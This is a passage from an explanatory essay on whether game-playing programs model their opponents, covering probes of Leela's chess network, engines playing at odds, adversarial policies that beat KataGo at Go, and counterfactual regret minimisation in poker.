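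*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to lines of up to seven moves, counting both sides, and found that probes could read the opponent's replies with high accuracy as well. But when a reply landed on a square that no other move in the line used, changing the network's activations for that square had no significant direct effect on its choice. So the network contains information about the replies, but may use it only indirectly, if at all. Cruz can't say whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

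A newer paper, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), breaks a Leela network's calculations into thousands of simpler components, many of which have a meaning chess players can recognise. One component responds to the opponent's knights, and another mostly to squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate. In a position where White could give checkmate at once, the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues found that the network was giving too much weight to defence. The components they describe concern where the opponent's pieces are and what those pieces can do, and none concerns what the opponent has noticed.

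### Why a represented move is not a represented belief

Suppose a probe finds the pawn capture on g6 inside the network. The network could represent it as the only legal reply, the best reply, or the reply Black will choose because of what Black believes. Black has no alternative in this puzzle, so all three give the same move whatever Black believes. Jenner and colleagues needed predictable replies to test for look-ahead, but that predictability makes their puzzles poor tests of whether the network represents an opponent's beliefs.

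Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learned from self-play, so the reply it represents is probably the one Leela would play as the best move in Black's place.

Some programs display the reply they predict from the opponent. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator to solve chess puzzles from pictures of the board. One version produces a short video of the coming moves, including the opponent's. It learned the opponent's replies from puzzle solutions, which contain the best replies rather than the mistakes of particular players.

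Another, simpler reason to doubt that the Leela studies could have found a belief is that the version of the network examined by Jenner and colleagues and by Cruz receives only the current board. Its internal numbers are therefore the same whether Black has seen the coming checkmate or is about to overlook it. Any numbers that represented what Black believes would have to differ between the two cases.

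A better experiment would use a network that also receives evidence about the opponent, and test it on pairs of cases with the same board but different beliefs. Researchers could look for a component that differs between the two cases, copy it from one to the other, and check whether the predicted reply changes to match. A matching change would be good evidence of a represented belief, but none of these studies of chess networks has run this experiment.

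Examining a system's internals does not always show what it will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct solution appears in the middle of Leela's network but not in its final output. The signs of look-ahead were much the same as in puzzles that the network solves. But in the last layers, a bias toward safe play displaced the solution, which usually involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

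Predicting the network's move from its look-ahead would have given the wrong answer on all 8,648 puzzles. This supports Dennett's practice of checking a description against behaviour. But someone who saw only the final move would have wrongly concluded that the network had missed the solution. The behavioural view can accommodate this only by also counting what the network does when researchers interfere with its internal workings, which makes it much less of a view about behaviour alone.

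### A lookup table that plays identically

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. He used it to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. The chess version is a table listing the move that a particular engine would play in every position. Chess has too many positions for anyone to build this table, but a table for noughts and crosses is easy to build. Each of the nine squares holds a nought, a cross or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions.

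The lookup table makes every move the engine would make, so the behavioural view implies that either both reason about the opponent or neither does. But the table only finds the row for the current position and returns the move listed there, without comparing replies. If reasoning about an opponent means working through what the opponent could do, only the engine does it.

Real engines make the example less far-fetched. They switch from search to a precomputed endgame table when few enough pieces remain, and nobody could tell from the quality of their moves when this happens. On a strict view that only the process counts, an engine that has considered its opponent's replies for 60 moves stops doing so once it switches to the table.

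Defenders of the behavioural view can reply that someone had to fill in the table, and that nobody would know what to write in each row without a search or something equally good. On this account, the reasoning happened earlier, when the programmer's computer worked out the moves, and the table only stores the results. This reply is sensible, but it relies on how the table was made, so it gives up the claim that behaviour settles the question.

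Dennett's own version can give a different answer, because whether the table counts as an intentional system depends on who is predicting it. Someone who has the table can predict its move from the design stance by reading the row, without mentioning beliefs or goals, while someone who sees only the moves does best to treat the table as a player that wants to win. This is consistent, but it explains which description is useful to whom, and the original question was about what the planner does.

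Dennett also says that a belief requires more than stored information. His example is a man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read. Critics could make the same point about the table, which holds the right move for every position but uses each row only for that position.

In practice, tables are incomplete, and testing them on new positions reveals the gaps. Razlighi and colleagues compared their image generator with a program that found the most similar position in the training data and copied its move. On 10,000 new puzzles, the image generator found the best move 56.0% of the time and the copying program 18.6%. When a change to a single piece changed the best move, the generator found the new one in 39.5% of cases and the copying program in 6.7%. Behaviour is therefore good evidence against a small table, although it can never rule out a complete one.

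The table is less of a problem for the behavioural view when the question is whether a system models beliefs about beliefs. It copies the engine's moves, which never depend on what the opponent wrongly believes, so both are first-order systems at most. But a larger table could list every possible history of what the opponent has seen and done, along with the move that a player who knew exactly what the opponent was thinking would choose. This table would pass every behavioural test that separates modelling beliefs from following simpler rules, and an observer would have to look inside it to discover that it only looks up stored moves.

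## What happens when the opponent is not the one assumed

In chess "at odds", the stronger player starts without one or more pieces to give a weaker opponent a chance. At queen odds, an engine starts without a piece usually valued at nine pawns. It can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, but minimax assumes the opponent will make none.

### Lost positions and perfect replies

If an engine could search to the end of the game, it would score every move from a lost position as −1 and have no basis for ranking them. Real engines stop sooner and compare estimates, so they choose the move that has the least bad estimate against the best reply.

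Suppose an engine that is a queen down can either exchange rooks or sacrifice a pawn for an attack. It scores the simple position after the exchange at −0.90, and the sacrifice at −0.95 because one difficult reply stops the attack. The engine exchanges rooks. But suppose its human opponent would lose 2% of games after the exchange and 40% after the sacrifice, and win the rest. The exchange is then worth 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and the sacrifice 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. The engine chose the much worse move against this opponent because it scored both positions, correctly, for an opponent who never errs.

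### Leela's contempt setting

In July 2023, the developers of Leela Chess Zero added a setting to the engine that accounts for its opponent's strength. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from each position. The user enters a rating for Leela's side and the difference between the two players' ratings, and the program adjusts the three chances to match. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against them.

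This can change which move the engine chooses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that between equal players a quiet position leads to a win in 5% of games, a draw in 90% and a loss in 5%, while a sharp position leads to a win in 35%, a draw in 30% and a loss in 35%. Both are worth 0 on average. Against a much weaker opponent, the chances might become 10%, 87% and 3% in the quiet position and 55%, 25% and 20% in the sharp one. The averages are then 0.07 and 0.35, so the engine chooses the sharp position.

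For games at knight odds, the Lc0 project suggested setting Leela's rating to 2,700 and the rating difference to 250. This describes an opponent rated 2,450, about the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. The contempt factor in chess programs of the 1970s affected only whether to accept a draw, whereas Lc0's setting changes the value of every position.

The contempt setting does not change the network's move probabilities, however. The search still tries the same replies first for the opponent and still finds combinations that a player of the stated strength would miss. The Lc0 project advised users to let the search run for at least 10,000 positions to get the intended effect. The setting therefore describes a particular opponent, and the user can change it for the next one, but it predicts results rather than the opponent's moves or likely mistakes.

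### Training against imitations of people

As the next remedy, Leela's developers used training games to teach its network about human mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they retrained it on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. The new network then played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had an extra knight in each. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three earlier matches against grandmasters at the same odds. Leela's match was unofficial, but the difference is too large for luck to explain.

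A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games against one of Leela's odds bots, identifies the imitation engine as Maia, a family of networks trained to predict human moves. The commenter, who is not certain of the details, says that Maia played only in the training games and took no part in Leela's own search. If so, Leela still uses its own network to choose the opponent's replies during a game. Its estimates of positions reflect what it learned about human error, much as the learner that kept walking into a trap had absorbed its old opponent's habits. In the example above, a network with this training might score the pawn sacrifice higher than the exchange of rooks, even though it has no record of who is playing.

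The estimates also reflect people in general. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that Leela could in principle use a particular player's past games to predict their likely mistakes, which would make it an even stronger opponent.

### Freezing the opponent's replies

Retraining did not stop the search from working against the network. According to the same comment, the odds bots used to get worse beyond about 1,000 simulations per move, because the longer search refuted their best ideas. Joshi's search-contempt, a version of Monte Carlo tree search for such games, deals with this by limiting how much the simulated opponent can learn:

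- At the planner's own nodes, the search uses the ordinary PUCT rule throughout.
- At an opponent's node, it uses PUCT until the node has had a set number of visits.
- After that, it keeps the opponent's mix of replies as it stands and picks later replies at random in the same proportions, however well or badly they turn out.

In the earlier example, move B averaged 2.3 after 100 visits because 30 of them went to the opponent's mistake, a reply worth 10. In an ordinary search, that average falls towards −1 as visits continue. If the search freezes the mix of replies at 100 visits, about 30% of later visits still go to the mistake, so B's average stays near 2.3 and the planner still ranks B above A, which is worth 2. The later visits also improve the planner's own moves further down the tree.

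Joshi ran the queen-odds games described earlier with both kinds of search, against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

The two searches examined the same number of positions, so the gap of 56 percentage points in the last row comes from how they chose the opponent's replies. One author ran this test against one opponent, and the gap could be quite different against another. Joshi also reports that search-contempt raised the Leela bots' ratings against people online by 150 points, enough on the Elo scale to increase an expected score from 50% to about 70%.

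The frozen mix describes a weaker version of Leela, not the actual opponent. The gain therefore required only a description of the opponent that was less wrong than assuming perfect play.

The same assumption can lead to bad moves if the opponent is strong. Joshi describes a game in which Leela played itself and each side froze the other's replies after only five visits. White could have kept the game level with a solid rook move. It pushed a pawn instead because the network rated the resulting position at about 0, and five visits were too few to find its true value of −0.82. An opponent who searched for longer would have won from there.

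### The Leela odds bots in 2026

By March 2026, Leela could give odds to grandmasters at blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. In Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports on a bot that starts without its queen while its opponent starts without a knight. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore the bot over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes a side, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the players an extra second per move.

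At the slower speed, international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against the bot. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose international blitz rating is above 2,700, finished ahead, winning the prize by 20 points to 14. The next best player lost 25 to 32. Kaufman estimates that the bot performed at an international blitz rating of about 2,580, and he expects its results to worsen as its opponents get more time to think.

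The prize games are better evidence than casual games against the bots. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage for themselves, and that people copy the bot's fast pace and so play worse than usual. Players competing for money have reason to try harder and to keep playing while they are ahead.

Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day. He said later that many fast games against Leela's queen-odds bots had helped him prepare. He could learn how the bot played, while the bot relied only on its general training about human players.

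### The dispute over Stockfish at queen odds

In 2023, before Leela's queen-odds bots appeared, an amateur rated roughly 1,100 used chess at odds to test how far greater intelligence can make up for fewer resources. The question came from a debate about advanced AI, in which some people argue that humanity would have no more chance against a much more intelligent system than a beginner has against a grandmaster. The amateur replied that a beginner can beat a grandmaster by starting with enough extra pieces.

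By the Elo formula, the amateur had about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish 14 on equal terms. The amateur won nine games out of ten with an extra queen, about half with two extra bishops, and about one in fifty with an extra rook. The amateur won by avoiding large mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, exchanging all the bishops and knights increased the amateur's material advantage from 30% (39 points against 30) to 50% (27 against 18).

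Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. It plays as if the opponent will answer perfectly, so it has little reason to avoid exchanges or set traps when it is far behind. Later results with the Leela bots supported this objection. At queen odds, they beat many people who could easily beat Stockfish at the same odds. The win rates in the experiment therefore reflect Stockfish's assumed opponent as much as the value of a queen. The objection does not refute the amateur's broader claim that some disadvantages are too great for skill to overcome. Xiong beat Leela, and weaker players could presumably do so with more than a queen's advantage.

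Stockfish may also have done poorly because it had learned to evaluate ordinary positions, and its estimates may have been unreliable on a board where one side starts without a queen. Leela's developers noticed something similar when they introduced contempt. The engine still played reasonably without a rook and a knight but badly without a bishop, which is a smaller loss, so the handicap's size alone can't explain the difference. Retraining on odds games doesn't separate the two explanations, because it taught Leela about both unusual positions and human mistakes. Joshi's test does more to separate them. Both searches started without a queen, and changing the opponent's assumed replies was enough to raise the win rate from about 25% to 82%. Unfamiliar positions may have made Stockfish's problem worse, but the assumption of perfect replies was probably a large part of it.

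### How weak players beat strong Go programs

A weak opponent can beat a planner if it can predict how the planner will respond. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and was far stronger than any human. The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

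The attacker used Monte Carlo tree search with one change. At its own nodes it chose moves as usual, using its own network, but at KataGo's nodes it drew a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave for that position. Wang and colleagues explain that a program in self-play can reasonably use its own network for both sides, because the opponent is a copy of it, but that doing so against a different program would be a mistake.

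In the A/B tree, suppose the opponent's network assigns 90% probability to the mistaken reply after B, the one worth 10. The attacker values B at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 and plays it. Further search doesn't lower this value, because the opponent's probabilities stay the same.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to be much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions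 per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99%, and the estimate often did not reflect the danger until one move before KataGo lost the ring. An expert player on the team learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

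### How much the attackers relied on predicting KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested their first attacker with two models of KataGo in its search. The simpler model used only the move probabilities from KataGo's network and left out KataGo's search. The full model ran KataGo's whole search at every node where KataGo was to move. Against KataGo searching eight positions per move, the attacker won 15% of games with the simpler model and 88% with the full one. Since the attacker was otherwise the same, better predictions of KataGo's moves account for the difference.

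Accurate prediction mattered less for the attacker that used the ring. It already won so often with the simpler model that the full model brought no improvement, at least when KataGo searched no more than 128 positions. But when Wang and colleagues matched this attacker against other strong Go programs, it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have since beaten both programs with the ring method, so both have the weakness, and the attacker's low scores were probably due in part to its wrong predictions.

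The attacker had an opponent model even in the strict sense, since its search contained a description of KataGo that the researchers could have replaced with one of another program. The version that needed less compute only predicted KataGo's moves. The trap worked partly because KataGo was mistakenly confident, but the attacker only had to represent the moves that followed from that confidence, not the confidence itself. The full version came closer to modelling beliefs because it simulated KataGo's search, including KataGo's own estimates of each position, but it used those estimates only to predict KataGo's next move.

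KataGo's defeats show that the minimax guarantee offers little protection when the evaluation function is wrong. The program that beat it loses to amateurs, and could not have won if KataGo had had exact values for every position. KataGo needed no information about this opponent to defend itself, since evaluating ring-shaped groups correctly would have been enough. But it learned to evaluate positions through self-play, against an opponent that misjudged these groups in the same way.

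### Defences that stopped only known attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different version of the attack, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

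Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was the continued training on example positions by KataGo's developers. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo trained against it. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type that KataGo and similar programs used.

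| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used some form of the ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 positions per move.

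The defences had some effect. In the nine-round series, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games. A new attacker that had played no part in the earlier rounds won 81% of games against the final version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but defending against an attacker that can adapt is much harder. KataGo's training on some rings of stones did not carry over reliably to others, whereas a human who has learned to protect one ring can protect them all.

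Because the weakness also appeared in a different type of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of choosing moves may have little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while an attacker looks for weaknesses. Joshi suggests using search-contempt in self-play. It steers games towards positions that the network misjudges, as with the pawn push above, so that the next round of training can correct the errors. Joshi did not test whether this protects a program from attack.

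### When a wrong model is worse than none

The Go attackers could run the network they wanted to predict, but most planners have to guess what their opponent will do. Goodman and Lucas measured how much guessing wrong hurts a planner's performance in their war game, in which two armies fight over eight to ten places joined by roads. They wrote several simple commanders to serve both as opponents and as models of opponents. A cautious one attacked only when it outnumbered the enemy ten to one. A bolder one attacked at three to one and never moved troops to reinforce a position.

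They gave these models to two planners, the one that improves a sequence of its own actions through random changes and one that uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each version played 500 games against the cautious commander.

| Model of the enemy | Games won by the sequence planner | Games won by tree search |
|---|---|---|
| The cautious commander (correct) | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| The bolder commander (wrong) | 48.0% | 51.8% |
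| An enemy that never acts | 53.2% | 49.6% |

The sequence planner did better when it assumed the enemy would do nothing than when it expected the wrong commander. Tree search did slightly better even with the wrong commander than with an inactive enemy. Differences of two or three points over 500 games could be chance, but Goodman and Lucas found the same pattern in tests with 2,000 games per setting. When they kept the model of a cautious commander but varied the real commander, the model helped the sequence planner only if the real commander waited for odds of nine or ten to one.

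Goodman and Lucas think a wrong opponent model harms the sequence planner more than tree search because the sequence planner puts equal effort into all four actions of its plan, and so relies on predictions well into the future. Tree search spends most of its effort on the next action. Shortening the sequence planner's plans to a single action reduced the harm but did not eliminate it, so this can be only part of the explanation.

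The planners also played a tournament against all the commanders and the other versions of each planner. The sequence planner did best without an opponent model, winning 57.0% of its games on average, compared with 53.9% for its best version with one. The best tree-search planner chose the enemy's moves within its own tree, as AlphaZero does. It did worse against a given commander than a planner with the correct model of that commander, but better overall. A planner that doesn't know whom it will face may therefore do well to assume an opponent like itself. This is some support for the way ordinary chess engines plan, although the war-game planners were only about as good as a human novice.

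Prediction also takes time that a planner could use for search. In the war game, a model of any kind roughly doubled the time per decision. Goodman and Lucas gave every planner the same number of simulations rather than the same time, so their win rates don't reflect this slowdown, and a comparison at equal time would be less favourable to the models. For the Go attackers, the increase was far larger, because fully simulating KataGo multiplied the attacker's computation by the number of positions KataGo searched, or about 4,096 times at the setting used in many of the tests. Wang and colleagues found this impractical at such settings and mostly used the model that needed less computation.

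### Close games without an opponent model

A program can also adjust its level of play to its opponent without any description of that opponent. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, wanted a program that gives weaker players a close game. They kept the usual minimax assumption that the opponent picks the reply worst for the planner, and changed what the planner aims for. In their first version, the planner tries to get a result as close to zero as possible:

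min over x of | min over y of g(x, y) |,

where g is the planner's payoff, as before, and the bars mean that the sign doesn't count. In the second version, the planner chooses the smallest positive result it can get, and if every result is negative, the one closest to zero.

Suppose the A/B tree has a third move, C, which guarantees the planner 8. Minimax plays C, because 8 is the highest of the three values. The first version plays B, because −1 is closest to zero. The second plays A, because 2 is the smallest positive value.

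Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested both versions in seven board games, including chess and draughts. The planner had strong evaluation functions and 20 seconds per move, while its opponent had weak ones and one second per move. Ordinary minimax won 94.8% of the games. The first version lost about 69%, probably because it too often accepted slightly losing positions. The second won 21.5%, drew 54.1% and lost 24.4%, nearly an even score.

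The second version adjusts because the opponent's mistakes change the position. After a mistake, the planner may find several advantageous moves, and it chooses the one with the smallest advantage, which gives back most of the gain. If the opponent plays well, there is little to give back. This worked less well against a very weak opponent, a tree search with no evaluation function. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the planner's average result was still 0.38, compared with 1 for ordinary minimax. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave have not tested the program on people.

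Keeping a game close is easier in one respect than winning from a lost position. A planner that is a queen down has to predict roughly which mistakes its opponent will make so that it can steer towards them, whereas the balanced planner can wait for any mistake and respond to the resulting position.

Like an ordinary engine, the planner would choose its move in the same way from the same position against a beginner or an expert. Someone who watched it draw with both might wrongly conclude that it had judged each player's strength.

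## Whether hidden information forces a planner to model beliefs

A chess engine can judge a position without knowing how the players reached it, because everything that matters is on the board. In poker, a bet is evidence of a strong hand if the player bets only good cards, but not if the player bets every hand. A planner deciding whether to call therefore seems to need some idea of what the other player knows.

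### Why ordinary search fails when choices are hidden

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. The first player searches one move ahead and needs a value for each of the three positions it can reach. In equilibrium the second player picks each shape a third of the time, so all three positions are worth 0 and the search may choose rock every time. But a second player who notices this will switch to paper, making rock worth −1, so the value of rock depends on how often the first player plays it.

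Minimax does no better on this tree. As in matching pennies, every fixed choice has a worst case of −1, so nothing in the search leads it to mix them.

The same thing happens in Kuhn poker, a small card game that Harold Kuhn published in 1950. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. Player 1 can check (pass) or bet one chip. After a bet, player 2 either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, player 2 can check or bet, and if player 2 bets, player 1 must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses 2 chips after a called bet and 1 chip otherwise.

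Some of the choices are easy. A player facing a bet should always call with the King and never with the Jack. Betting the Queen gains nothing, because the Jack would fold and the King would call.

The value of betting the King is harder to determine because it depends on what player 1 would have done with a Jack. If player 1 never bets the Jack, player 2 should fold the Queen, and betting the King earns 1. If player 1 bets every King and half its Jacks, player 2 should call with the Queen, and betting the King earns 1.5 on average. A search that gives each position a single value, as minimax does, cannot account for this dependence.

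### Bluffing and calling in Kuhn poker

When player 1 bets, the pot holds three chips, and a call costs player 2 one more. So calling with the Queen is better than folding if more than a quarter of player 1's bets are bluffs. If player 1 bets every King and a third of its Jacks, exactly a quarter of its bets are bluffs.

The table shows the sum of player 1's average results with the Jack and with the King at three bluffing frequencies. Player 1 always bets with the King.

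| Share of Jacks that player 1 bets | If player 2 always folds the Queen | If player 2 always calls with the Queen | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A third | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Half | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

For example, in the middle row, when player 2 folds the Queen, the King earns 1. Bluffing with the Jack wins 1 against the Queen and loses 2 against the King, for an average of −1/2, and checking the Jack loses 1. The Jack therefore averages 1/3 × (−1/2) + 2/3 × (−1) = −5/6, and the values of the two cards add up to 1/6.

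Bluffing with a third of the Jacks gives player 1 the best worst-case result, so player 1 can find this frequency in the same way as a security level. The calculation uses the sizes of the pot and the bet, not player 2's timidity or memory. If the bet were two chips, a call would cost 2 to win 4, and player 1 would have to bluff with half its Jacks to make calling and folding equally good for player 2. The calculation doesn't show whether such a bluff deceives anyone.

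The other frequencies come from similar sums:

- Player 2 calls with a third of its Queens. A bluff with the Jack then costs player 1 an average of 1, the same as checking.
- After a check, player 2 bets every King and a third of its Jacks.
- Player 1 answers that bet by calling with two thirds of its Queens, so that player 2's bluffs also cost the same as checking.

Neither player can now do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. Player 1's average results in the six possible deals are:

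| Player 1 holds | Against the Jack | Against the Queen | Against the King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | – | −2/3 | −4/3 |
| Queen | 1 | – | −5/3 |
| King | 1 | 4/3 | – |

These add up to −1/3. The six deals are equally likely, so the value of the game to player 1 is −1/18 of a chip per hand. Player 1 has other equilibrium strategies with the same value. It can bet the Jack anywhere from never to a third of the time, as long as it bets the King three times as often and adjusts how often it calls with the Queen.

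A planner that assumed the worst about the hidden card would play differently. It would fold the Queen to every bet, assuming the opponent held the King, and would never bluff with the Jack, assuming the opponent would call. An opponent could bluff with every Jack and win whenever the planner held the Queen.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Ordinary poker has far too many decisions for anyone to work out by hand. Programs solve it, or get close, with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program plays against itself and keeps a score for every action at every decision. The score, called regret, measures how much better the program would have done by always taking that action there. After each round it adds

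w × [u(a) − u]

to the regret R(a) of action a. Here u(a) is the average result of taking a at this decision, u is the average result of the program's current mix of actions, and w is the probability that the deal and the other player's choices lead to this decision. The program leaves its own earlier choices out of w, as if it had been trying to get there, and this is why the regret is called "counterfactual".

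A rule called regret matching then sets the probability of each action for the next round:

p(a) = R⁺(a) / ΣR⁺.

R⁺ equals R when R is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum is over all actions at that decision. If no regret is positive, the program chooses each action with equal probability.

Player 1's Jack shows the rule at work. The weight w is 1/3 in every round, so it cancels out and can be ignored. In round 1 both players act at random. Betting the Jack averages −0.5 and checking it −1.25, while the even mix of the two averages −0.875. The regret is therefore 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking, and in round 2 player 1 bets every Jack. But the same rule has meanwhile led player 2 to call with every Queen and King. Each bluff now loses 2, while a check would lose only 1. The regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.625, and the regret for betting stays at 0.375. In round 3, player 1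 bets the Jack with probability

0.375 / (0.375 + 0.625) = 3/8,

which is already close to the equilibrium range of 0 to 1/3. The probabilities keep swinging from round to round, but as Brown and Sandholm explain, the average strategy over all rounds converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

In this procedure, the program plays only against a copy of itself. It can work out what would have happened after a different choice because it has access to the strategy of every player in that round. The procedure uses no evidence about any other player.

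### What a belief is in these programs

A planner that searches during play has to stop at a depth limit, and it needs values for the positions there. Those values depend on which cards each player is likely to hold. CFR on a complete game tree doesn't need them because it follows every line of play to the end of the game.

One solution is to search over public belief states, which consist of everything both players have seen and a probability distribution over each player's private cards. Brown and Sandholm describe how the two-player poker program DeepStack estimated the value of a leaf from these distributions. According to *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), a later program, ReBeL, combined search over public belief states with learned models.

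The distributions come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose player 1 bets in Kuhn poker and player 2 holds the Queen. Before the bet, player 1 was equally likely to have the Jack or the King. In the equilibrium above, player 1 bets a third of its Jacks and all its Kings, so

P(Jack given a bet) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4.

The public version is what an onlooker who could see neither card would calculate:

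| Card | Probability that player 1 holds it | Probability that player 2 holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/2 |
| King | 3/4 | 1/8 |

Player 2's distribution has changed too, although player 2 hasn't acted yet, because a King in player 1's hand can't be in player 2's.

The 1/3 in the formula is an assumption about how player 1 plays, which these programs take from the strategy they have computed for player 1. If the real player 1 bets every Jack, the correct probability is 1/2, but the program still calculates 1/4. With the Queen, calling would then average 0 and folding −1, so the program, which calls a third of the time, averages −2/3. Its strategy is still safe, because player 1's extra bluffs do no better than checks would have done, but someone who knew how this player bets would do better by always calling.

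### Whether the planner models another agent's beliefs

One reason to say yes is that the planner uses a probability distribution over its own cards. It can see its own card, so it needs this distribution only to represent what the other player has reason to think. When player 1 bluffs with the Jack, its calculation includes an opponent who considers a King three times as likely as a Jack. A chess engine has no comparable distribution, because both players see the same board. The ice cream van example also depended on a difference between what Carla and the boy could see.

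On the other hand, anyone who knew the strategies and had watched the betting would calculate the same distribution, so it isn't specific to any one person. This is why the state is called public. The program doesn't check whether this opponent has calculated the distribution, or could. Someone who believes that minimax contains no opponent model could regard these probabilities as a step in a calculation, like the 3/8 in the uneven version of matching pennies.

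In such a system, an opponent who gives the King a probability of 3/4 when the planner holds the Jack is unlucky but doesn't hold a false belief. A quarter of these bets come from Jacks, so 3/4 is the right probability for someone who can't see the card.

An opponent who was wrongly certain that the planner never bluffs would take every bet to mean a King and would fold every Queen. To represent this mistake, the planner would need both its actual strategy, which bets a third of its Jacks, and the strategy the opponent attributes to it, which bets none. It would apply Bayes' rule to the second strategy to infer the opponent's beliefs, and it would then bluff with every Jack, because a bluff would average −1/2 instead of −1.

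A public belief state can represent only one strategy per player, and it assumes that both players know these strategies. DeepStack and ReBeL therefore could not separately represent an opponent with this false belief. M*, the nested search described earlier, allows one player to be wrong about the other, but its models describe how players evaluate a board that both can see.

These programs model beliefs in a narrow sense. They represent what another player can't know and how likely that player should consider each possibility, but they don't represent a player who has misunderstood the game or the people in it. Hidden information doesn't strictly require even this narrow modeling, because CFR on the complete Kuhn tree finds the same bluffing frequencies without a separate table of beliefs. (Its weights w contain much of the same information, since they depend on how often the other player's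 choices lead to each decision.) The explicit distributions become useful when a planner cuts the tree short and searches from the middle of a hand.

### Pluribus

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It computed a basic strategy through self-play with a version of CFR, without any data from human games. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

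During play, Pluribus searches for a better strategy for its current situation. It first works out how it would act with every hand it could hold, weighting each hand by how likely it was to reach this point with that hand under its own strategy. It then acts on the hand it has. If it bet only with the best possible hand, its opponents would learn to fold, so it has to bet with some weaker hands too.

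Pluribus's search also deals with the rock-paper-scissors problem. At the depth limit, it lets every player choose among four ways to play the rest of the hand: its basic strategy and three variants that fold, call and raise more often, respectively. The equivalent in rock-paper-scissors would be letting the second player switch to always choosing paper. A first player who always chose rock would then lose every time, so the search would favor a mix of all three moves.

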